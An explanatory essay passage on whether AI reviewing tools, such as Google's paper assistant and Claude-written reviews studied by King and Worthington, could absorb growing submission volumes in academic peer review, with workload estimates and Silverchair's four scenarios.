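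Tools that help authors can improve papers, but they don't reduce the number of reviews. Before the deadline for its 2027 conference, ICLR let authors run one paper each through a Google tool that looks for gaps and unclear passages. The tool had already been used at other conferences, including ICML, where 35.4% of authors with theoretical results who chose to answer a survey said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Reviewers don't see the tool's feedback, and ICLR doesn't use it in its decisions.

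Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard go further and suggest that journals could end the routine use of human reviews. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays reviewers well to comment on drafts, and had a Claude Opus model review the same papers. GPT-5.5, another company's model, rated the AI review above the human one in every pair. Times Higher Education reported that three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgments. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that would be 26 of 30 judgments, a small sample.

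Musgrave, who reviews for political science journals, points out a more serious weakness. The judges did not have the papers, so they could tell which review was better organised and more detailed but not which was right. King and Worthington mention that AI models tend to prefer AI-written text, but they did not test whether the judges were responding to style. Their result is good evidence that AI reviews look better to experienced editors, but only studies whose raters knew the papers can show whether such reviews catch more errors.

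In one such study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI systems' points were ones no human had raised. But the AI systems also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, because they misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of long documents or exaggerated minor problems.

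The scientists who rated the reviews spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or nearly ten minutes each. An AI review in the study made about four criticisms, so a human expert could check a whole review in roughly 40 minutes. This is far less than six hours, but the editor would learn only whether the AI's points are right, not what the AI missed.

King and Worthington propose that authors submit a paper together with an AI review, produced with the journal's official prompt, and their reply to it. The editor would decide from this file, with the help of another AI review based on a private prompt, and ask for human reviews only when necessary. In the 2020 estimate, a paper that went to reviewers took 15.3 hours of their time on average. Suppose an editor needs an hour for each file:

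| Share of papers that still get ordinary human review | Hours per paper | Increase that the same hours could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| All, as now | 15.3 | 1 |
| Half | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| A quarter | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| A tenth | 2.5 | 6.0 |

If editors used this system instead of the triage methods above and sent a quarter of papers to reviewers, the upper end of the range would rise from 2.8 to about 5. Even with the best results for pay and wider recruitment, editors could absorb a tenfold increase only by sending about one paper in ten to human reviewers. Readers would then have to rely on an editor's one-hour judgment for the rest.

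An AI report can help an editor even when some of its points are wrong, because the editor can ignore those. Replacing the human decision is riskier, partly because AI reviewers make similar judgments. In one comparison of criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers, 21.0% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AI systems and 3.1% when both were people. At about nine criticisms per human review, a second person would repeat roughly a quarter of the first reviewer's points. At four criticisms per AI review, a second AI system would repeat about 60% of the first one's. A second or third AI report therefore adds much less than a second or third human one, and all the AI reports may miss the same error.

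Authors can also revise their papers until the AI report contains few objections, since the proposal requires them to run the official prompt themselves. A clean report would then be weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it is today. Private prompts would reduce this problem only as long as they stayed private and made the model check for different things. King himself asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science".

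Lean helps in another way, because a machine-checked proof does not depend on a model's judgment. It saves hours of human reading, but few fields outside mathematics and computer science can state their claims in a form Lean can check.

### Silverchair's four scenarios

Silverchair's 2026 report on peer review ends with four possible futures, without odds for any of them:

- a managed evolution, in which small changes absorb the pressure
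- a selective collapse, mainly at lower-tier journals and those that handle a high volume of papers
- a professional transformation, which would take coordinated investment on a large scale
- a decentralised disruption, which may be further along than most publishers realise

Small reforms could plausibly let human review keep up while submissions stay below about 2.8 times their present number, but only if journals adopt most of the reforms and they work as well as hoped. Professional reviewing could go further, but at ten times the 2020 volume and $250 per review, fees would total about $55 billion a year.

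Selective collapse can happen without anyone deciding on it, and the small journals where submissions have grown fastest are the most exposed. Different scenarios can also happen in different fields at the same time. For example, a well-funded medical journal can pay its reviewers in the same year that an AI company puts hundreds of theorems in a public repository without any journal helping to check them.
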